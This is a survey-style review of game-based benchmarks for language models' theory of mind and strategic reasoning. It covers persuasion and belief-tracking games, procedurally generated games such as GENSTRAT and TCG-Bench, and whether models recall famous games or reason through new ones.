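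*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a persuader chooses which facts to reveal to a target. The target was a bot that followed its assigned values and answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, succeeded in 65% of games when it could see what the target knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it succeeded in 6%, about what a persuader would achieve by revealing facts at random. The 124 people who played the first version of the experiment succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when it was hidden. When it was hidden, people asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts (2.5 per game, compared with 5.3).

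In a follow-up experiment, people played the target, using values the researchers assigned. When persuaders could not see what the target knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The samples were small, at just over 40 games each. Still, the jump from 6% to 51% shows how much the result depends on the target. A person might volunteer useful information or give in to confident rhetoric, so a persuader can win without working out what to ask. The bot was a stricter test because rhetoric could not sway it, but it may also have disadvantaged persuaders who rely on normal conversational cues.

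### The four games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun use four games because they consider theory of mind to be several abilities that a single score would mix together.

| Game | What the players do | What it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim a number and decide which claims to challenge | Reasoning about bluffs and about what the opponent expects |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Exchange messages, then cooperate or defect, for 15 rounds | Keeping track of trust and promises |
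| Text-Dixit | One player gives a clue to a scene and predicts how confident the other will be | Judging what a partner knows |
| Say the Same Thing | Choose words at the same time until they match | Finding common ground |

Strategic Claim fits the five requirements best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only hidden facts are the partner's intentions. A player who plans to defect can promise to cooperate as easily as one who means it, so the promise is informative only if some players tend to keep their word. The players also didn't know when the game would end. If they had known it would last 15 rounds, the equilibrium would have been to defect throughout, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and the same logic then applies to each earlier round. When the ending is unknown, cooperating can be the best choice for players who expect the game to go on long enough. The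 models cooperated about 90% of the time, but it is hard to say whether they played well without an equilibrium for comparison.

In Text-Dixit, the storyteller and the guesser both see descriptions of six surreal scenes, such as a grandfather clock melting over a park bench while chess pieces march past. Only the storyteller knows which scene is the target. The storyteller picks two to four words from a list as a clue, such as "time" and "march", and predicts how confident the guesser will be, from 0 to 100%. The guesser then picks a scene and reports a confidence level. To predict that level, the storyteller needs some idea of how the clue looks to someone who doesn't know the answer.

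The main measure for this game depends only on the gap between the predicted and reported confidence. A storyteller could therefore do well by giving a clue so obvious that any guesser would be almost certain. The measure also penalizes errors lightly because it subtracts the square of the gap. A storyteller who predicts 70% when the guesser reports 90% still scores 96 out of 100.

In Say the Same Thing, two players start with different words and have up to 20 rounds to choose the same one. If they match in round *t*, each receives 100 + 5(20 − *t*) points, which is 195 in the first round and 150 in the tenth. If they never match, both get the same small consolation score. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ranked the models by comparing the two players' scores in each game, much as chess ratings depend on who wins. But the scores were always identical, so every game was a draw and every model kept its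 starting rating of 1500 however well it played.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first attributed the equal ratings to the task being too easy, and later realised that the scoring made them inevitable. The task was also easy. In the 264 games without corrupted answers, 99.6% of pairs found a matching word, and 63% did so in the first round. Comparing models by their average score across many partners would avoid the problem of draws, but it would mostly measure how quickly the models matched.

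In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a matching game in which the best word depends on who knows what. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon try to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If both know the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect them to choose "bicycle", which relates to neither profession.

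The study tested 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word with its partner almost every time in the first two cases, while most of the others did so only 20–30% of the time when just one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. The study used only ten scenarios, included no human results, and paired each model with a copy of itself. The designers also relied on their own judgement to decide which words to expect. Two players who both chose "fabric" would still win the game, and a player could reasonably doubt that its partner would think of "bicycle".

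### Tell, ask or pass

*Zero, Finite, and Infinite Belief History of Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Tang and Belle, 2024) was an early attempt to turn false-belief stories into a game. A model plays a warehouse manager who watches items move around a locker. When owners come to collect their items, the manager has to name the place where each owner expects to find them. The model always scores by reporting the owner's belief, so it never has to decide whether that belief matters.

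*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) added a decision about whether to communicate. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a story in which players enter and leave a room and move objects between a bag, a box and a basket. Players inside the room see everything that happens there, while players outside know only who enters and leaves. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that player answers, the model can tell another player what is in a container or ask another player about one, and its team loses half a point for doing either. It can also pass without losing any points.

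Suppose B will answer and the model can identify what is in the bag. Telling B raises the score from 0 to half a point if B is wrong about the contents, but lowers it from 1 point to half a point if B is already right. The best move therefore depends on what B believes, and the model has to infer that belief without being asked about it. Ackerman tested this in four conditions.

| Condition | What the model must work out | Correct action |
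|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | Whether its own information may be out of date | Ask the teammate if so, otherwise pass |
| Teammate Knowledge | Whether the teammate missed a change | Tell the teammate if so, otherwise pass |
| True vs False Belief | Whether a teammate who has left is still right | Pass if so, otherwise tell the teammate |
| Teammate vs Opponent | Whether the player who has or needs the information is on its side | Ask or tell a teammate, but not an opponent |

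In the last condition, lying is also correct when the opponent is about to answer, because a successful lie could make the other team lose a point. In every condition, a model that always chose the same one of the two plausible moves would score 50%.

In Teammate Knowledge, a teammate who knows the answer is still in the room and a teammate who is wrong has left, so a model can get every case right by telling the answer to any teammate who has left. In True vs False Belief, the teammate has always left but is sometimes still right, so the same rule scores only 50%.

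### What the models did

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on 26 scenarios, each with a different combination of who knew or believed what. Each model played every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers, and each person played every scenario once. The models came from seven developers, and the oldest dated from May 2024. Some models had to reply with their move immediately, some could write out their reasoning first, and some did both in separate runs.

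Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance on Self Knowledge. Models did better on the other tasks, especially newer models. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98% on both Teammate Knowledge and True vs False Belief but 50% on Self Knowledge. Ackerman writes in the summary that models older than GPT-5 failed every task without written reasoning, but GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on Teammate Knowledge.

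High scores on Teammate Knowledge did not always mean that a model was tracking beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% on that task but only 60% on True vs False Belief. Seven of the more capable models averaged 89% on the first and 64% on the second, roughly as expected if most of them usually told anyone who had left the room. In one story, B left after watching C put an orange in the bag. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. When it could reason first, it passed after working out that B had already seen the orange.

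With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, including Self Knowledge. The largest improvement was in holding back unnecessary information. Models that reasoned first were more likely to lie to opponents, although the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

Ackerman then made the stories harder by adding either irrelevant events or changes of belief. Irrelevant events made little consistent difference to models that answered immediately, which averaged 68% on Teammate Knowledge with the original stories and 70% with the longer ones. Changes of belief lowered their scores. For example, someone might replace the object in the bag while B is away, making B's belief false, and then put the original back, making it true again. Ackerman compared these stories with others that had the same number of events but fewer changes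 of belief, so length alone cannot explain the drop. This is some evidence that the models were following beliefs, but the bookkeeping problems seen in longer false-belief stories could also explain the drop, because changing a belief usually means moving the important object again. Models that reasoned first also did worse with more changes of belief, and irrelevant events sometimes confused them too. Neither problem appeared on Self Knowledge.

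Two further experiments tested whether the models had simply misunderstood the game. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The seven capable models' average score rose from 64% to 97% on True vs False Belief and from 53% to 92% on Self Knowledge. With the list, they could evidently follow the rules and choose a sensible move. The seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement, so they also had trouble choosing the move.

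In the other experiment, Ackerman kept the stories but asked six of the capable models direct questions. When asked what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. When asked whether they themselves knew for certain what was in it, they were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Was asking always the right answer?

The ten people did well on all four tasks, but Ackerman recruited them through Slack channels about AI alignment and suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than average. Their results show that people can understand the game and agree with most of its intended answers, but the group is too small and unusual to support precise claims about "human-level" performance, and Ackerman avoids detailed comparisons with it.

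The designer's choice of correct actions is a more serious problem for the Self Knowledge result. In one story, C puts an apple in the box and you leave while the others stay inside. You will have to say what is in the box, and Ackerman counts asking B as the correct action. If you think the apple is still there with probability *q*, passing and answering "apple" earns you *q* points on average. Asking B and getting an honest answer earns you half a point, because half a point is deducted for asking. Asking is therefore better only if *q* is below one half, and the rules don't say how often players move things. Someone who knows that the apple might be gone, but thinks it probably isn't, should pass.

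A pass in this condition may mean that the model forgot the contents could change or that it judged a change unlikely. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, considered the second possibility in one of its written answers. It calculated that asking would earn half a point, while passing would earn a full point if the brick, the equivalent of the apple, was still there. It passed, and Ackerman's scoring counted that as an error. The conditions about a teammate's beliefs avoid this ambiguity because the story states what happened while the teammate was away.

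The models did poorly on the direct questions even though these carried no penalty, which supports Ackerman's interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-chat were each right about their own knowledge only 52.5% of the time. The experiment with the list is less helpful, because the list reminded the model that things could happen while it was out of the room. A smaller penalty for asking would make the original test clearer. If the penalty were a tenth of a point, asking would be the better choice for anyone less than 90% sure the apple was still in the box.

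## How does procedural generation stop a model from recalling the answer?

In procedural generation, a program produces test cases from random inputs, so researchers can make new ones on demand. How well this prevents recall depends on which part of the test is new. If the program only renames the people in a story, the solution may already be in the model's training data, whereas a program that invents the rules creates a test with no published solution for the model to recall.

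| What is new | What a model can no longer reuse | What it can still reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Names and story | A stored answer to that exact question | The solution of the game behind the story |
| Cards or numbers dealt | A record of that particular hand | A strategy for the whole game |
| Payoffs | A strategy worked out for the old stakes | A formula that works for any stakes |
| Hidden content, such as secret cards | Tactics for particular cards | Experience with the game's basic rules |
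| Rules and structure | A solution to the game | General strategic knowledge |

General strategic knowledge helps in every row, as designers intend.

### New stories for known games

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) retells known games as new stories. It starts with games in which two players each choose between two options. Such a game has four possible outcomes, which each player can rank in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's options doesn't change the game, so every game appears four times in the 576. That leaves 144 types, one of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

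GPT-4o wrote five stories for each type, on subjects such as business, law and transport, and people checked that the stories kept the original structure. The Prisoner's Dilemma might become a story about two bus companies deciding whether to cut fares, where cutting fares replaces defecting. The story is new, but in equilibrium both companies still cut fares. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma can give that answer without further reasoning.

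In the test, a model must list all of a game's equilibria in which each player sticks to one option, and only a completely correct answer earns credit. In results from 2025, the best models nearly solved the plain version, which lists the payoffs as numbers, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 93% and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scoring 99%. Several models did worse when the game was presented as a story. On games with no equilibrium of this kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86% on the plain version and less than a quarter of that on the story version.

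This drop could mean that the models had learned to solve payoff tables from examples in their training data, or that they misread the stories. A model has to extract eight payoffs from the text, four for each player, and one mistake can change the answer. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also made the test harder by asking for solutions to three, five or ten games at once, giving credit only if all were right. This lowers scores even if the reasoning gets no harder. A model that solves each game 93% of the time would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. Their "nested" games are more interesting because a player has to accept a worse result in one game to get the best result in a more important one.

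### New deals and new stakes

Dealing new cards prevents a model from replaying a hand it has seen, but only if there are many possible hands. Kuhn poker has just six deals, so a short table of instructions covers the whole game.

The precedent for generating test cases comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A random seed, a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, determines each level's layout, appearance and starting positions. In the usual test, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), researchers train a program on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then test it on levels drawn from the full range. Leading learning algorithms did significantly worse on the test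 levels in all 16 games, so part of what they had learned applied only to the levels they had practised.

In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) object to benchmarks that create new instances of well-known games, because the best strategies stay the same across instances and the web is full of advice about them. A new hand of a famous card game calls for the same strategy as the last one, whereas a new Procgen level can require a new route.

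Changing the payoffs prevents more kinds of recall if the best strategy depends on the exact amounts, as the correct bluffing rate in Kuhn poker does. But in the games Wang and colleagues used, the answer depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so raising the highest payoff from 4 to 7 doesn't change the answer.

### Public rules and secret cards

Alrashed and colleagues keep part of the game secret in their own benchmark, TCG-Bench, a two-player trading-card game similar to *Magic: The Gathering*. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions stay in play and attack, spells work once, and tricks take effect when triggered. In a sample card set, Fireball does 2 points of damage, while Counterattack blocks a direct attack and does 1 point of damage to the attacker.

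The game's program and a set of practice cards are public, but the 30 cards used to rank models are private. A model reads what its cards do at the start of the game, so it can't have learned tactics for them beforehand. If the private cards leak, the researchers plan to replace them and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

This plan has two weaknesses. First, testing a commercial model sends the card descriptions to the company that runs it, and the study tested Gemini and Grok models this way. The researchers' security plan mainly covers outsiders who study the public program, the website or the game logs. Second, replacement cards may be easier or harder than the cards they replace. Alrashed and colleagues say that swapping cards keeps results comparable over time, but Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with the practice cards against the same opponent.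 They treat the difference as a sign that the two sets have little in common, but it also shows that a new set can change a model's score substantially.

The opponent is a simple program with adjustable strength. For each legal move, it simulates random games to the end and chooses the move that wins most often. The simulations assume that the model holds the same hand as the program and moves at random, so the program doesn't try to infer the model's actual hand. The models won 35.8% of games on average when the program simulated one game per move, and 2.5% when it simulated 1,000. The 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the required answer format caused some of their losses. When the researchers accepted any legal move mentioned in the answer, Qwen3-235B's win rate against a weak opponent rose from about 20% to 33%.

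To measure how much exposure to a game can raise a score, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They present this as evidence that new instances of a known game don't solve the problem of contamination. The result does show that a little practice with a game can raise a score substantially, but the model may have learned the answer format or become a better player without memorising anything. A comparison with a model given the same amount of unrelated training would have helped, but they report only the original model's score.

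### Games written by a language model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 language model invent 1,000 two-player games. For each game, o1 wrote a rulebook, a program to run it, and a description of the possible moves. This cost $1,162. The researchers then created opponents through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself and its earlier versions.

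Most of the games were unusable. Some crashed, some never ended, and some had too many possible moves for the self-play programs to learn. To check that each opponent was beatable, Verma and colleagues also saved four versions of each self-play program during training and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the opponent for language models. These checks left 126 games.

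In the last check, each pair of versions played only six matches. Two equally good players would finish six decisive matches 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time by luck, so some of the 126 games may reward skill less than the check suggests.

In May 2025, standard models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won between 7% and 10% of their matches, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won between 31% and 36%. These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. Verma and colleagues expect that stronger models will also write harder games. When they repeated the process using GPT-4o to write the games, only 10 of 1,000 were kept, and eight of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe.

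A game with new rules can still have a familiar solution. In Isolation, one of o1's games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. No one may claim a square next to a claimed one, and a player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the line. This strategy is well known from other games, and it doesn't require reasoning about what the opponent believes or intends.

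Verma and colleagues used plagiarism-detection software to check that their games differed from one another, but left comparing them with existing games to future work. *OmniGameArena* (2026) used a more direct check for video games, showing a model screenshots and asking it to name each game and explain how it works. The model recognised many of the games in earlier benchmarks and could describe their rules, but did much worse on the new ones. A similar check would be easy to run on written rulebooks. It would catch a copy of tic-tac-toe, but might miss Isolation, where the familiar part is the winning trick.

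### How GENSTRAT builds a game

Shadarevian and colleagues took a different approach with GENSTRAT. An ordinary program assembles each game from prepared parts, which gives the researchers more control over what comes out. All the games in their main benchmark are two-player betting games with hidden cards, a family that includes Kuhn poker. The program works as follows:

1. It starts from a seed. The same seed and settings always rebuild the same game. One setting runs from 0 to 1 and controls how often complicated features appear. At low values, the games resemble Kuhn poker.
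2. It draws up a graph of phases, which is a map of the stages of the game and the order in which they can follow one another. Stages include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at hidden cards.
3. It fills in the details, such as the ranks and suits in the deck, the number of cards in each hand, who bets first and how hands score at the end.
4. It adds branch conditions, which decide whether a stage takes place. For example, players may get the chance to swap cards only if one of them holds a king.
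5. It writes the rulebook. Each part comes with its own explanation, and the program joins these together. The model receives the result as its instructions.
6. It plays the game 2,000 times with random moves and rejects the game if it fails any of several tests.

A game fails if random players make more than ten moves each on average, or if one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. It also fails if more than 40% of its branch conditions are nearly always true or nearly always false, because those branches lengthen the rulebook but add little to the game. Finally, it fails if more than 20% of its stages occur in fewer than 5% of deals, or if any branch can never occur. The researchers tried 12,351 seeds, and 2,000 passed.

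These tests catch games that are lopsided, too long or full of unused rules. But because random players don't look for good moves, the tests can't detect obvious winning strategies or choices that no sensible player would make.

### One generated game

Seed 4643 produced a game for two players, Alice and Bob, with eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Each player has 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and receives three cards. Two cards stay in the deck.

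A model that bets heavily on kings because they are usually strong in poker will often lose under these scoring rules. A 10 is worth 10 points, a jack 11, a queen 12 and a king 13, but a player then loses 3 points for each king and gains 3 for a pair of jacks. Two kings and a queen therefore score 32 and lose to a 10, a jack and a queen, which score 33.

Before the betting, some players may secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets a look if her cards are all of one suit, which happens one time in seven. Bob gets a look if his cards are all of one suit or include at least two clubs, which happens four times in seven. Bob therefore has a clear information advantage, and the researchers have every model play both seats.

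In the first round of betting, a player can bet from 1 chip to all 7 they have left. If a player bets 4 or more and the other calls, the betting ends. After a smaller bet, or no bet, both players draw a card and play a second round with bets of 1 chip.

If the second round takes place, the draw has emptied the deck and each player holds four of the eight cards, so both can work out the other's entire hand. Just before the draw, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. This look is useless because the draw reveals the same information without that risk. The player with more chips also gets a further look, which the draw makes equally useless. A model that notices this is reasoning well about the rules, but it isn't reasoning about its opponent.

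Now suppose Alice bets 4 and Bob calls. The deck still has two cards. If either player has a pair, both must secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Their choices move a few chips and determine who draws an extra card:

| | Bob presses | Bob holds | Bob bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | Bob draws | Nobody draws | Alice draws |
| **Alice holds** | Alice draws | Nobody draws | Nobody draws |
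| **Alice bluffs** | Bob draws | Alice draws | Bob draws |

The best three-card hand, two jacks and a queen, scores 37. The worst four-card hand scores 40, so anyone who draws the extra card wins the pot, which now holds at least 14 chips. If Alice has the better hand, a large bet can make a likely win depend on guessing what Bob will choose. She has to consider this before she bets, even though the rulebook explains the choice much later.

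A published poker strategy would not help Alice with any of this, but general knowledge would. For example, it helps to read the scoring rules before judging a hand, count the cards that are left, and consider what a bet will lead to. Shadarevian and colleagues argue that when several players interact, a small addition to the rules can make the strategic problem much harder. The extra card in this game is an example of such an addition.

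### Choosing 50 games

Many of the 2,000 games that passed are alike. To get a varied set, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each game six rough scores for features such as size and risk, then chose 50 by repeatedly adding the game farthest from all those already chosen. This covers a wide range but over-represents unusual games, so a model's average over the 50 may differ from its average over all the games the program can produce.

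They then measured the 50 games more carefully on five axes. The measurements come from simple programs playing each game many times, so the results don't depend on how well language models play.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players run into |
| Temporal contingency | How much the choice between moves depends on unseen cards and later play |
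| Opponent dependence | How much the choice between moves depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much players lose by planning without taking their own cards into account |
| Precision | How much a slightly wrong move costs |

Game 4643 is larger than most of the other 49 games (82nd percentile) and has higher temporal contingency (88th percentile). It is near the middle on the remaining axes.

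The names of the axes can mislead. A high "temporal contingency" score can come from luck as well as planning. For example, a player might guess how a hidden coin has landed, winning a chip if right and losing one if wrong. Neither guess is better on average, and the difference between their payoffs depends entirely on the coin. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that this kind of game gets the highest possible score, even though it has a single move and nothing to plan.

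"Information" measures how useful it is to consider your own cards. It doesn't measure how much you could learn about the opponent's cards from their bets, which is what matters for a test of theory of mind. A game could score highly because players should bet strong hands and fold weak ones, even if the opponent's behaviour revealed nothing about their cards.

Opponent dependence comes closest to what this kind of test needs, but it does not measure how much a player gains by adapting. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated that gain separately by comparing the best move against a particular simulated opponent with the best move against the whole group. It was close to zero in all 50 games, at most a twentieth of the typical variation in a deal's result. The simulated opponents all followed randomly generated strategies, so real opponents may differ from one another more than these did. Still,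 a game can be entirely new and hide half its cards without giving a player much reason to study the opponent.

### Bad games and uneven difficulty

A program can easily replace bad games, but discarding them changes the mix of game types. In Verma and colleagues' collection, games about choosing and manipulating numbers grew from 20% before filtering to 37% afterwards, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. The researchers suspect that number games are easier to program correctly. The surviving games may therefore favour models that are good at arithmetic.

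A generated rulebook can also disagree with the program that runs the game. Verma and colleagues played 10 of their 126 games by hand and found that all 10 followed their rulebooks, though some had built-in limits, such as a game about prime factors whose fixed list of primes stopped at 50. Even if one game in five had a serious error, a sample that small would miss the problem about 11% of the time. GENSTRAT makes such errors less likely by attaching the text of each rule to the code that carries it out, although some of its rulebooks still left out details.

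New games also vary in difficulty, which makes scores hard to compare. If a model wins 40% of its matches on this year's games and 30% on next year's, the new games may be harder or the opponents stronger. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing old and new models on the same fresh games, but then they have to pay to run the old models again. A single run of o1 on Verma and colleagues' benchmark cost $2,547, more than twice the cost of creating the games.

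An opponent's strength is also hard to judge in an unfamiliar game. Alrashed and colleagues tried replacing their simple opponent with a more elaborate one that searches a tree of possible moves, but the new opponent was weaker. Qwen3-235B won 56% to 66% of its games against it, compared with 12% to 33% against the simple opponent with the same number of simulations.

### Learning the generator

A program can produce endless new games, but it builds them all from the same set of parts. A developer with access to the program could train a model on thousands of its games. A new seed would then be much like a new deal of a familiar card game, because the model would have learned the usual stages, the style of the rulebooks and the tricks that tend to work.

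Developers already train language models on generated tasks. *RLVE* (2025) describes a large collection of such tasks for reinforcement learning, and criticises an earlier study for not ensuring that its test problems came from task types the model had never practised. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains a model on games, then tests it on new seeds to measure how well it has learned those games, and on reasoning problems from elsewhere to see whether anything carries over.

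The generator can also end up in training data. Alrashed and colleagues searched a large public collection of code that developers use to train models, and found traces of the full source code of TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. A model trained on that code could learn how TextWorld builds its adventures, even if it had never seen the one used in a test.

Training on generated false-belief stories can teach a model a narrow skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models improved a great deal on the kinds of stories they were trained on. On OpenToM, a set of stories left out of the training, they scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% before training. One model trained on stories from the ExploreToM generator fell from 27% to 14.5% on questions about the conversations in FanToM. Larger models may generalise better,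 but a high score on new stories from a familiar generator would have overstated these small models' theory of mind.

Keeping the seeds secret does not prevent this kind of learning, because a developer can train a model on games generated from other seeds. Keeping the program secret would help, but other researchers could not then check how it works. A designer can also add new kinds of stages or scoring rules after a model's training has ended, and compare the model's results on games with and without them. A model that does well only on the games without them has probably learned patterns specific to the original generator.

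## Do models play new games differently from famous ones?

A model that plays a famous game better than a new one may be relying on memory of the famous game, or the new game may be harder. A test can separate these explanations by changing only the game's story or only its payoffs. If only the story changes, the best move stays the same, so a model that chooses its move from the payoffs should play as before. If only the payoffs change, a model that relies on memory may keep making a move that is no longer the best.

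### Changing one thing at a time

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual story but altered payoffs. Normally, a prisoner who defects while the other cooperates goes free, and the other serves five years. In the altered version, the cooperator goes free and the defector serves five years. If both cooperate, each serves three years, which is the usual sentence when both defect. Cooperating is now the selfish choice, because it means three years instead of five if the other prisoner cooperates, and no time if the other defects. A model that defects because that is the standard textbook answer would be helping the other prisoner and hurting itself.

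*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies, in which one player, Row, wants the two choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ. The well-known answer is to choose each side half the time. Suppose Row earns 2 points for a match on Right, 1 point for any mismatch and *k* points for a match on Left. If Column chooses Left with probability *q*, Row's two choices are equally good when

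*kq* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 1/*k*. When *k* is 2, Column should choose Left half the time. When *k* is 8, Column should choose Left only one time in eight. Row should still choose each side half the time, because Row's mix depends on Column's payoffs, which haven't changed. A model that recalled "half and half" would look right as Row and wrong as Column. The study also varies the names and order of the choices, which should make no difference.

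A prompt can also reveal the answer. The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the game's name and its equilibrium, in which both players defect. A model that defects may just be following this hint. Some of the study's other games have random payoffs, no familiar name, and moves called Circle and Square.

Since the early chatbots, researchers have tried to separate the effect of a game's story from the effect of its structure. Lorè and Heydari did so in *Strategic behavior of large language models* (2024) by using settings such as diplomacy or a casual friendship. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and showed little grasp of the game's structure. GPT-4 showed a better grasp of the structure, and Llama 2 showed the best.

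Vonderlind (2024), in *Automatically Testing the Out-of-Distribution Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs/AGI Systems*, tested three leading models of the time on tic-tac-toe and on new games that a program had built from a small language called Grid-Games. The models performed very differently on the new games than on tic-tac-toe. But tic-tac-toe is one of the simplest games, so the difference could reflect difficulty as well as familiarity.

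### Familiar games with new payoffs

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open models on classic experiments with altered payoffs. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Accepting always earns the other player more, but people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total.

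In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, and so earns more by rejecting any lower offer. Each model responded twenty times to each fixed offer, ranging from 10 to 50 points. Offers between a third of the total and 40 points are informative because a player who copies the usual human behaviour would accept them, while one who compares the payoffs would reject them.

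Only one of the twelve models, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1, set its cut-off for accepting offers in the right place. It was also the only one trained to reason. It rejected more than 95% of offers of 10 to 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two others moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough.

Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted offers of 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than rejecting them. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised cut-off. But Qwen3-32B had no cut-off in the ordinary game, where memorised human behaviour should be most likely to appear. It may instead have adjusted to the new payoffs, but not far enough.

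Other models failed the changed-payoff test in ways that memorisation doesn't explain. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. People usually reject such a low offer in the ordinary game, so the model was neither responding to the payoffs nor copying how people play.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives better evidence of recall. In the ordinary ten-round game, people defect more in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though defecting lowered its score. That timing is hard to explain without some influence from the familiar game.

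These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's leading models. The one reasoning model's success is encouraging, but it is a single case.

### Mistaking the prompt for memory

Small changes in presentation can also change how a model plays. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the words and payoffs the same, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often. Only 8 of 71 changes of this kind had a clear effect, but a researcher who changed the story and the order together could easily mistake the effect of the order for a failure of memory. Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment doesn't show whether memory explains its play either, since the answers in Bin Tareaf's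 study predicted none of the measured behaviour.

A naming game shows how easy it is to misjudge whether a model is recalling a known result. Twenty-four copies of a model meet in random pairs, and each copy tries to pick the same name as its partner from a list of ten. With five of the models, every one of the first twenty pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. People take much longer to settle on a name, so Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were reproducing the experiment's known outcome instead of negotiating.

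But every copy had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own shuffled list, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach agreement. They had originally needed 50, the earliest point at which the study's rule could detect agreement. The copies still shared a preference for certain names, but part of the instant agreement had come from seeing the list in the same order.

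### Unfamiliar, or just harder?

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between famous and new games. Qwen3.5-9B solved textbook games perfectly. It was also tested on unnamed games, given as tables of random payoffs, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Even counting the best of four attempts, it found a good enough solution to 34% of games with two choices per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A simple rule that picks the choice with the best worst case solved 72% of the smallest games.

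Nie and colleagues conclude that success on named games reflects recall instead of computation, but their comparison changes too much at once to establish this. In a textbook game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer is a single move for each player. Many random tables require a set of probabilities for each player, and the model had to write these in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time. Changing only the names of the textbook games would be a better test of recall.

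Difficulty can produce a similar drop without memorisation. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on all 144 types of game with two choices per player, the same set that TMGBench retells as stories. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, chose the standard game-theoretic answer less often as games became more complex. The correlation between complexity and choosing that answer was −0.40 to −0.42, compared with −0.44 for people on the same games. The people had probably not memorised the simpler games, so the similar decline suggests that the complex ones are harder. The reasoning model GPT-OSS scored close to the maximum, and its correlation was much weaker (−0.18).

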